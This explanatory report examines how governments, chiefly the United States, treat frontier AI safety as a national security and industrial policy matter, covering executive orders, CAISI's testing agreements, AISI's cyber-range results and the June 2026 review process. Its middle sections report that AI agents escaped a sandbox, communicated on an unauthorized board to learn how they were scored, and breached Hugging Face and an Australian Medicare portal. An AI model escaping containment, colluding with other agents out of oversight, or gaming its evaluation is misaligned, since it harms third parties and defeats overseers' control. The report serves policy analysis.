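# AI safety in national security and industrial policy: what governments are doing and what forecasters expect

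## What does it mean to treat AI safety as a matter of national security or industrial policy?

AI safety is work to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. Loss of control means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. Most of the worry concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. For years governments handled AI much as they handle other commercial products, through laws on privacy, discrimination and fraud. Since about 2023, the United States, China, Britain and the European Union have also brought in some mix of intelligence agencies, armed forces and economic planners. These bodies have different aims and legal powers from civil regulators, and the intelligence agencies and armed forces do much of their work in secret.

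### The terms

National security means protecting a state, its people and its political order from dangers that threaten their survival, above all foreign attack. Industrial policy is government action to shape which industries grow, where they grow and who owns them. For AI, it mostly covers chips, data centers, electricity and skilled workers, along with export controls, which forbid sales to named countries or buyers or require a license for those sales.

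Broadly defined, AI security is the part of AI safety that deals with deliberate attackers and threats to the state, including cyberattacks, weapons development and theft of models. Official American definitions are narrower. President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) limits AI security to protecting AI systems from attack, theft and damage. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines AI security similarly but does not define AI safety. Under the narrow definition, a spy who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) creates an AI security problem, while a criminal who uses the same model to hack a hospital creates an AI safety problem. Under the broad definition, both are AI security problems. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists the lack of a shared vocabulary for "AI security" as a problem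 to fix.

Translation makes this worse, since the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, measured which words were most closely associated with "safety" in official AI texts from 2023 to 2025. The top word was "health" in the European texts, "robustness" in the American ones and "stability" in the Chinese ones. They conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to govern different things. That conclusion goes further than the method supports, because word counts can't show what officials do, but the finding is a good reason not to assume that two governments that both endorse "AI safety" have agreed on anything.

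Political scientists use the word securitization for the process by which an issue comes to be treated as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) applies the theory to AI in the United States. In this theory, someone with authority, such as a president or an intelligence chief, tells an audience that a danger threatens the survival of something it values, usually the nation. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take steps that people would otherwise resist, such as secrecy or emergency powers. Officials can also securitize an issue without a speech, by starting to handle it as a threat. An audience can be persuaded of a danger that isn't real, and a real danger may not be securitized. Road accidents, for example, kill far more people than terrorism does, but governments don't assign them to intelligence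 services.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also distinguish talk of threats from talk of risks. A threat usually involves an adversary and calls for urgent defense, outside the normal rules if necessary. A risk is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, and it calls for precautions such as testing, monitoring and safety margins. Both differ from normal politics, where officials trade an issue off against other goods. In 25 American documents and statements, they found that government bodies used both kinds of talk, depending on their mandates, while technical organizations more often described AI as a danger to humanity. This difference matters because a danger to everyone gives rival states a reason to cooperate, while a danger to the nation is a reason to get ahead of its rivals. The sample is small and they chose it themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how common each kind of talk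 is.

### One risk, three government offices

Four federal bodies matter most in the American case:

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. It sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, put its budget at only $10 million a year in mid-2025.
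- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Director of National Intelligence oversees the country's 18 intelligence organizations, including the NSA.
- The Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, runs the armed forces, and the NSA is part of it too.

A model that is very good at finding flaws in software can help both defenders and attackers. Nearly all large programs contain errors that let an outsider break in. Whoever finds such an error first can repair it or exploit it, and finding it takes the same skill either way.

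A consumer regulator would ask whether the company described its product's safeguards honestly and whether customers lost money or private data. It would apply existing law on fraud and unfair practices, mostly after someone had complained, and would usually publish the result. If the company had kept its promises and the model had harmed no customer, the regulator might have no case.

The NSA would care about who gets a model that can speed up cyberattacks, and when. Biden's 2024 memorandum gave the agency 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid, classified tests of how much a model could speed them up. The NSA would also want to keep foreign spies away from the model's weights. Unlike a consumer regulator, it has some reason to want the model for itself, and even to keep a particular flaw quiet, because a flaw that lets a foreign service into American networks may also let the NSA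 into foreign ones. Security agencies are interested in defensive uses too. In 2023 Biden told the defense and homeland security departments to run pilot projects that used AI to find and repair flaws in government systems.

An industry ministry treats an AI model as a product that some country is going to build and sell. Its officials would ask whether domestic companies have the chips and electricity to make it, and which foreigners may buy the hardware to make their own. In the United States, the Commerce Department does this work. For example, it has authorized two Gulf companies, G42 and Humain, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance".

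A regulator tends to favor disclosure about an AI model, while a spy agency tends to favor keeping the same model secret and an industry ministry tends to favor selling it. In the United States, the department that promotes AI exports also houses the office that tests the models for danger.

### The United States from 2023 to spring 2026

On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Much of it was civil policy on workers, civil rights, privacy and consumers, but it also told the Commerce Secretary to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of the danger were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding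 and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

Developers had to tell the government about

- their training plans and how they protected the training process,
- who held the model's weights and how they guarded them,
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

The order used the amount of computing as a stand-in for a model's dangers, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Until Commerce set a better rule, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters that could perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report those too. A cluster that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would need about eleven and a half days to reach the general threshold. Belfield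 (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put OpenAI's GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models.

Belfield thought "profound national security concerns" had driven these early rules. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells read the order as mainly using the language of risk and regulation, with national security at stake. Both readings have some support, because Biden used security powers to impose fairly mild precautions. The order had a regulator's tone, and its reporting duty was paperwork. But its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law about supplying the national defense, and a companion rule on foreign customers of American cloud companies relied on emergency economic powers.

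The order also called for a separate memorandum on national security, which Biden signed on October 24, 2024. CSIS, in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, called the nearly 40-page document by far the most comprehensive statement of its kind so far. The memorandum is the clearest early case of a government putting safety, security and industrial policy into one document. On safety, it made the US AI Safety Institute (CAISI's former name) the main contact for AI companies and told it to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before release, covering cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to carry out malicious acts by itself. On security, it assigned classified cyber tests to the NSA and classified nuclear tests to the Energy Department, and told intelligence agencies to identify how foreign actors might disrupt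 or compromise the AI supply chain. The industrial part covered visas for skilled foreigners, faster permits for data centers and power lines, and public investment in AI technology. Nearly all of these instructions went to government agencies.

On January 20, 2025, Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Joe Biden's order on AI. It was one of 78 Biden actions canceled in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), in which Trump complained about diversity programs, immigration, inflation and climate policy but made no argument about AI. He made one three days later in *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). That order made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump also told officials to find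 and undo anything done under Biden's order that hindered that policy.

The 2024 memorandum was not on the January list. Trump ordered a review of all Biden's national security memoranda, and he did not replace this one until June 2026. So the order's reporting duty on companies ended at once, while the memorandum's instructions to security agencies stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months. The agencies may not have followed them fully in that time, since much of their work under the memorandum was subject to the review of Biden's AI policies.

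The institute also survived, under a different name. Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025, in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a "guise" for censorship and regulation, but he also promised that commercial AI would stay secure to "our national security standards". Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw the emphasis shift from safety to secure innovation, while MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing.

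Comparing the two lists of duties partly supports both views. The office remained the companies' main contact in government and kept its voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The Commerce Department's 2025 list dropped mostly the civil side of AI safety, including the 2024 memorandum's tests for harm to privacy and civil rights. It also doesn't mention risks from a system's own autonomy, although it is open-ended and doesn't rule out tests for them. The list added duties related to competition with other states, including checking foreign AI systems for hidden malicious behavior and resisting "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

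In December 2025 Trump signed another order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which opens with the claim that American leadership in AI will promote "national and economic security". In spring 2026, federal testing of frontier models rested on voluntary agreements, and the White House described AI mainly as a source of national strength. A new order on the security risks of advanced models followed on June 2.

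### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about AI and national security tend to conflate three claims: that AI is a security issue, that governments will treat it as one, and that they should. A person can accept any one of these and reject the other two, and each requires different evidence.

Whether AI is a security issue depends on what the models can do and who might use them, so the relevant evidence is capability tests and real incidents. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) argues by comparison that it is. The paper places frontier AI development among the "security-critical" sectors, alongside civil nuclear power, aviation and life-sciences research that others could use to cause harm, and proposes legally requiring companies to report incidents after release. In the United States, civil regulators oversee nuclear power plants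 and airlines, so someone could accept the comparison and still want intelligence agencies kept out of AI oversight.

The claim that governments *will* treat AI this way is a political forecast, and the evidence for it is government orders, budgets and new offices. By itself, this evidence doesn't show whether AI is dangerous, since officials can treat a harmless thing as a security threat. Such forecasts may also affect the outcome they predict. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay predicting that the American national security state would become deeply involved in building advanced AI. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that the essay was "performative" because telling influential readers that a national contest was coming made one more likely. This is plausible, but nobody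 has measured the effect, and officials had their own reasons to take an interest in AI.

Whether governments should treat AI safety as a matter of national security depends on whether security institutions would reduce the harm better than the alternatives, and with what drawbacks. The Federation of American Scientists' memo is one example of the case in favor. It proposes a much larger CAISI, with $67 million to $155 million a year to run it. Its director would be the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council, and could issue warnings through the channels now used for terrorism. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells instead favor ordinary policymaking with steady management of risks, which they think will last longer and leave more room for cooperation between countries.

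*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) raises a different worry, that treating AI as a security issue can lead to fewer safety rules. Once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, it argues, they have "a nearly irresistible argument against meaningful regulation", because any rule that slows a company down seems to help an adversary. Its example is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 Paris AI summit, which warned about "hostile foreign adversaries" weaponizing AI. The American record up to spring 2026 fits this worry fairly well. Biden used a national defense law to make developers report on their models, and Trump cited national security among his reasons for removing what remained of Biden's policy. Both presidents considered AI a security matter, but that did not settle what companies should have to do.

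## Why would governments treat AI safety as a security problem?

The case for bringing security agencies into AI safety rests on four premises:

1. Advanced models give small groups powers that once needed a state.
2. The harm can cross borders, and it can exceed what the company that built the model could ever pay for.
3. AI companies lack secret intelligence about threats, and they lack defenses good enough to stop a foreign state's spies.
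4. Governments have both.

Supporters conclude that governments should treat the worst AI risks as security problems. The evidence for the four premises is very uneven. Events in 2026 tested the claims about powers and harm quite directly, but the claims about what companies lack and what governments have still depend mostly on the judgment of people who work in the field.

### RAND's five problems

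In February 2025, RAND, an American nonprofit research organization, published a list of the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*. He said AGI was plausible enough to plan for, but didn't predict that it would arrive by any date. He asked the senators what the government would do if a lab announced that its next model could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of humans.

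He calls the first problem "wonder weapons". AI might suddenly produce a weapon so decisive that whoever has it first gains a large military advantage. His example is a cyberattack so thorough that the victim can't strike back in kind.

AI could also change the balance of power more gradually, through what Mitre calls "systemic shifts". It might favor forces that search over forces that hide, or large numbers of cheap weapons over a few precise ones. He draws on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology widely matters more than inventing it first. This conflicts with the worry about wonder weapons, which assumes that being first is decisive, and a defense planner can't know in advance which will apply.

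Mitre's problem of "empowered nonexperts" is the closest to the premise about small groups. He imagines AI as a "malicious mentor" that explains to an amateur, step by step, how to make a dangerous weapon. He uses the term "artificial entities" for loss of control, in which the AI itself becomes an independent actor and, in the extreme, resists being turned off.

The last problem is instability. Countries racing to build AGI may fear one another so much that the race itself starts a war. A government's beliefs about its rival's AI could matter as much as the rival's actual capabilities, so two countries could fight over a capability that neither has.

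Solving one of these problems can make another worse, a point Mitre stressed, according to *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), NSI's summary of his views. For instance, a government that hides its best models from spies also leaves its rivals to guess how good those models are.

Wonder weapons, systemic shifts and instability all concern competition between states. They give a defense ministry good reason to plan for AI, but a country could still leave the safety of commercial models to a civil regulator. Only amateurs with weapons and AI beyond human control are safety problems in the ordinary sense.

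How seriously to take the list also depends on what kind of technology AI is. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes three camps. One thinks AI is overhyped, one thinks it is a powerful but "normal" technology like electricity, and one expects systems that may escape human control. People in the second camp could worry a lot about amateurs and military adoption but give little weight to artificial entities.

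### Cyberattack

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had hacking abilities that the company judged too dangerous for public release. It limited access through a program called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start.

AI companies have an interest in making their products sound powerful, but outside tests largely supported this claim. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. In later tests, AISI found that a newer version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation,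 Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Neither simulation included defenders, and the model began each attempt with access to the network.

Mythos Preview quickly affected the policy debate. *After Mythos*, a think-tank memo that Rosen and Covino wrote while the White House was considering executive action, said the disclosure had strengthened the case for it. Trump's order of June 2 followed soon afterwards, though the timing doesn't prove that the disclosure led to it. The episode would understandably bother officials, because a private company had built a tool that any intelligence service would want and was deciding for itself who could use it. Rosen and Covino warned against building policy around a single model, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly had similar abilities already.

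AISI then spent five months designing, building and securing a harder test, called Zero Energy. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. In the earlier networks AISI had planted a route for the models to find, but this time it didn't. The models had to find their own way in, with a goal and no human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on December 1, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical times and costs:

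| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, so models went from no successes to succeeding on every attempt in less than five months. AISI had expected the network to stay difficult for much longer. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches the top cyber danger level, "Critical", if, for example, it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. AISI thought its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

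Several conditions limit what we can conclude. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, gives a long list, of which these matter most:

- AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't describe the versions that the public can use.
- Nobody was watching the network for intruders or responding to them.
- A setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. In effect, they began like an intruder who already has a foothold.
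- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services. Its software lacked recent updates, and one of its standard protections was off.
- AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

That last gap is a problem for the premise about small groups, which concerns what people can do with a model's help. But AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a larger budget or a skilled human partner could improve them.

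Results from tests on real products are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited software and hardware flaws in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but solved none in the hardest class. On the three lower levels, this is a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved between 14% and 17%.

Breaking into company networks never really required a state, since criminal gangs have done it for decades. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. News stories contrasted this with the five months AISI spent building the test network, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this comparison doesn't show how long human attackers would take. The tests do support the claim that skilled work which used to require experts now costs a few hundred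 dollars.

Small groups also need to obtain such a model without its safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter restrictions on hacking help and vets people who want fewer restrictions. Models that anyone can download are harder to restrict. In AISI tests reported by The Decoder, they trailed the leading closed models by about seven months on The Last Ones. If that lag holds, anyone could download a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities by about the middle of 2027. But it may not hold, because when AISI measured the lag earlier, it cautioned that the result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

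Criminals' use of AI has so far been less dramatic than the tests. In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

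But the NCSC added that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the agency expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without changing their goals much. There is good evidence that AI reduces the effort hacking takes and lets attackers do more of it. There is much less evidence that small groups have gained the powers of a state, although the December test makes that look much more plausible than it did in spring.

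### Biological weapons

Biological weapons are more frightening than hacking, but the public evidence on them is much weaker. Mitre himself told the Senate that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is not the same as building it.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial that tested that gap directly. In the trial, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use AI language models, while the other had only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance.

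This is better evidence than a written quiz, because the participants had to make things work with their hands. It is still inconclusive, because only four or five people in each group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It also tested beginners using models from summer 2025, which are far behind those of late 2026. A trained biologist, or a group with years to spend on the project, might get more out of a model.

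Rosen and Covino predict, but do not show, that biological threats from AI will emerge unless someone adds safeguards. Some of the relevant tests use classified data, so government officials may know more than the public, but outsiders cannot check. Nobody has publicly shown that AI gives small groups the powers of a state in biology, but the possibility is a reason for precaution and continued testing.

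### Harm beyond borders and beyond the company

In 2026, the clearest cases of AI causing trouble outside the company that made it happened without anyone intending harm. They came from AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox (a closed-off test environment) and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

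A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Martin's September article, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by quite basic means.

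These incidents are evidence for what Mitre called artificial entities, though in a mild form. Hundreds of agents worked together on something their operators had not intended, and the operators did not stop them in time. The agents were only trying to find out how they would be graded, which is far from resisting shutdown, but they still carried out a real break-in.

The Medicare case is also good evidence for the premise that harm can cross borders. An American company's agent got into an Australian government system, and Australia had no say over the company's testing and no early warning when something went wrong.

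The claim that the harm could exceed what a company can bear is sound in theory, but there is little evidence for it so far. A company can't lose more than it owns, so an accident that costs ten times its value hurts its shareholders no more than one that bankrupts it, and they have too little reason to prevent the larger accident. But nobody has shown that the Medicare or Hugging Face incidents did damage on anything like that scale. RAND (2026) suggests that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent problem, and that the value of AI will depend on what is left after paying for accidents, misuse and their knock-on effects. Many medium-sized incidents would be a different problem from a single ruinous one, and companies could insure against much of the cost.

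Governments don't automatically assign a harm to security agencies, even when it is very large and crosses borders. They mostly leave bank failures, which can spread across the world in days, to central banks and financial regulators. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates those regulators for the G20 countries, has voiced concerns about AI and cyberattack similar to the NCSC's, as has China's top intelligence official.

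### What companies lack and governments have

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) makes the fullest case that companies need the government's help. CSET says the Chinese state could currently steal the most advanced American models, and that even developing the option to protect some model weights from a state could take years. This is hard partly because a company has to guard the weights while huge numbers of strangers use the model. Rosen and Covino also think most frontier companies are exposed to highly capable state and criminal attackers.

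Both sources offer expert judgments without measurements. This is probably unavoidable, since competent spies hide their thefts and an agency that detects one may keep it secret. The premise is still plausible, because an intelligence service that intercepts another country's communications will learn things that no company could lawfully find out.

AI companies also have some threat intelligence of their own. Microsoft and OpenAI already work together to monitor attacks, and CSET thinks AI companies' knowledge of threats could help the agencies too. By December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found.

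The best evidence that governments have knowledge AI companies lack comes from nuclear weapons. A tester can't tell whether a model gives away nuclear secrets without knowing those secrets, so the US agency in charge of the nuclear stockpile evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. CSET wants the national laboratories and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, to continue using classified data to test for chemical and biological risks.

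The premise is weaker for defenses. American security agencies have long run secure facilities and can share what they have learned. But protecting a model that serves the public is a different job from protecting a secret network used by a few thousand vetted people. No agency has a finished solution, so CSET wants public funding for research on the problem, and Rosen and Covino propose starting with a small pilot project.

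Governments also lack information and expertise that companies have. If the US government tried to take over AI safety today, it would depend on the companies for much of what it needed to know. CSET complains that critical information about what frontier models can do sits inside private companies, and says the Department of Homeland Security, which it wants to prepare for AI emergencies, needs more AI expertise. According to Rosen and Covino, companies often use their strongest models internally before or instead of releasing them, while CAISI's testing agreements seem to cover only models meant for release. Rosen and Covino want Congress to write CAISI into law and give it at least $84 million a year, several times its mid-2025 budget.

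### Who should lead

If all four premises were true, they would show that governments hold secrets and skills that AI companies need, but not which part of government should be in charge. The case for putting intelligence and defense agencies in charge depends on a fifth premise, that these agencies would do more good by running AI safety policy than by sharing their knowledge with a civilian body that runs it. Supporters rarely argue for this premise separately, and skeptics should focus their challenge on it.

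The December test in Britain is a counterexample. AISI, a research organization in a civil ministry, ran it. SpecterOps, a private security company, helped to build the network, and the NCSC, which is part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped to review its design. AISI published the results along with the reasons to be careful about them. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC then told organizations to reassess their defenses. One test can't establish that this arrangement always works, but it shows that a government can use an intelligence agency's secret expertise without putting the agency in charge.

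Rosen and Covino call their memo a "national security playbook", but even they would split the work between intelligence officials and CAISI. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence would gather classified threat information and pass it to the people who defend networks, while CAISI would test models and handle reports from companies. CSET would also have CAISI bring companies and outside experts together to agree on good practice. It warns that too much government secrecy could create mistrust between countries and keep civil society from responding.

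A formula that security analysts commonly use makes the division of labor clearer. *Converging Risks* gives it as

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence.

Risk here is the product of threat (who wants to do harm and what they are able to do), vulnerability (the weaknesses that let them succeed) and consequence (the damage that follows). Halving vulnerability therefore reduces risk as much as halving the threat. Intelligence agencies are best at finding and disrupting threats. But the NCSC found that attackers with AI were exploiting familiar weaknesses, so software makers, hospitals and banks could prevent many of these attacks by fixing them. Civil regulators can press them to do so as part of their ordinary work.

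The agent incidents fit the security argument worst. OpenAI's agents were not working for an enemy, and secret intelligence about foreign governments would not have kept them in their sandbox, though better containment might have. Australia would have learned of the Medicare breach months earlier if prompt incident reporting had been mandatory. A civil regulator could enforce both containment and reporting requirements.

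Security agencies have a much stronger claim to lead when the adversary is a state or the knowledge at risk could help someone build a weapon. A civil regulator has no practical way to find a foreign agent inside an AI company, and it can't test a model for nuclear secrets that its own staff aren't allowed to know.

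## How does the United States check advanced models for security risks?

The US government checks advanced models mainly by asking companies to submit them before release, and no federal law requires companies to agree. The Commerce Department's CAISI has agreements with individual developers. An executive order Trump signed on June 2, 2026 added a more secretive process, in which the NSA decides which models need special handling. Ten days later, the administration used a separate law to force two of Anthropic's models offline, which gave companies reason to wonder how free they are to refuse.

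### CAISI's agreements

CAISI had agreements with five large developers before the June order. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reported that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the new agreements let government testers examine models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

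A test of the ordinary product partly measures how reliably the model refuses dangerous requests, but someone who stole the weights could train those refusals away. To learn what a thief could do with the model, testers need access to the stripped-down versions, which don't refuse such requests.

### Why Trump rejected the May draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on May 21, with technology executives invited to the Oval Office, but he canceled the event. Newsday quoted him as saying, "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China and everyone else. The earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model, according to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*, and the signed order cut this to 30.

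A source told Axios that David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, had secured the shorter window and kept the process voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*). Sacks and Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, also pushed for a clause ruling out licensing.

Journalists disagreed about how much the signed order differed from the May draft. Axios described the draft as stricter, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called it nearly identical. The Washington Times (2026) noted that the draft had also presented its reviews as voluntary. The clearest difference is the time limit, which matters a lot to companies that release models quickly. The administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI announced on September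 1 that GPT-5.6's successor, Astra, was coming. A 90-day review of Astra ending that day would have had to start in early June, before GPT-5.6 was out.

Thirty days is probably enough to run existing tests, but not to design a serious test for an unexpected ability. AISI's Zero Energy network, for instance, took months to build.

### What the June 2 order does

The order is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), number 14409. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

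1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure how good a model is at cyber operations, and they set a threshold. The NSA's director decides which models pass it, after consulting CISA and White House officials. Those models are "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules to protect trade secrets and to guard against insiders who might leak or steal the model.
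4. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners" who get the model early, so that they can use it to defend critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to the trusted partners, although news reports generally described them as a period before public release. Public release comes later, and Trump set no limit on how long the partner stage may last.

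The threshold depends only on cyber abilities. A model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's agreements to identify the risk.

If the benchmarks were public, developers could train their models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could see which abilities the NSA worries about. But classifying them means that a developer can't tell on its own whether its model is covered, and outside researchers can't check whether the threshold is sensible. The agencies may share their assessments "as appropriate".

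Trump also told the Treasury to work with the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. Participation is voluntary for AI companies and infrastructure operators. Many organizations now use AI models to scan the same widely used programs, so they are likely to find the same errors and overwhelm the people who maintain the software with duplicates and false alarms. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches. CISA is also supposed to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

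Under this arrangement, the NSA is among the first to learn of new flaws. It might prefer to exploit some of them rather than have them fixed, and the order has no rule for such cases.

The order's section on frontier models does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. So the government can't cite the order to block a release, and a company that declines to take part breaks no rule. But Trump left every agency's existing legal powers intact, and he gave companies no new right to sue if they think the NSA has misjudged a model. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step.

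### GPT-5.6 goes through an early version of the process

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and, DW reported, Anthropic's own foreign employees. Late that evening, the company disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026), presumably because it could not check every user's nationality.

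OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month while preparing its release, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, then asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small group of partners. According to Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

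OpenAI complied, opening GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies on June 26, although Altman said it had been planning an open launch. Axios, in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), wrote that the government had approved the companies' participation. OpenAI described them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". These descriptions imply different powers, since a government that approves customers can also refuse them.

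OpenAI complained that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept good tools away from defenders as well as everyone else. It said it went along because a short-term limit was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". It evidently thought that refusing could delay a wider release more than agreeing would.

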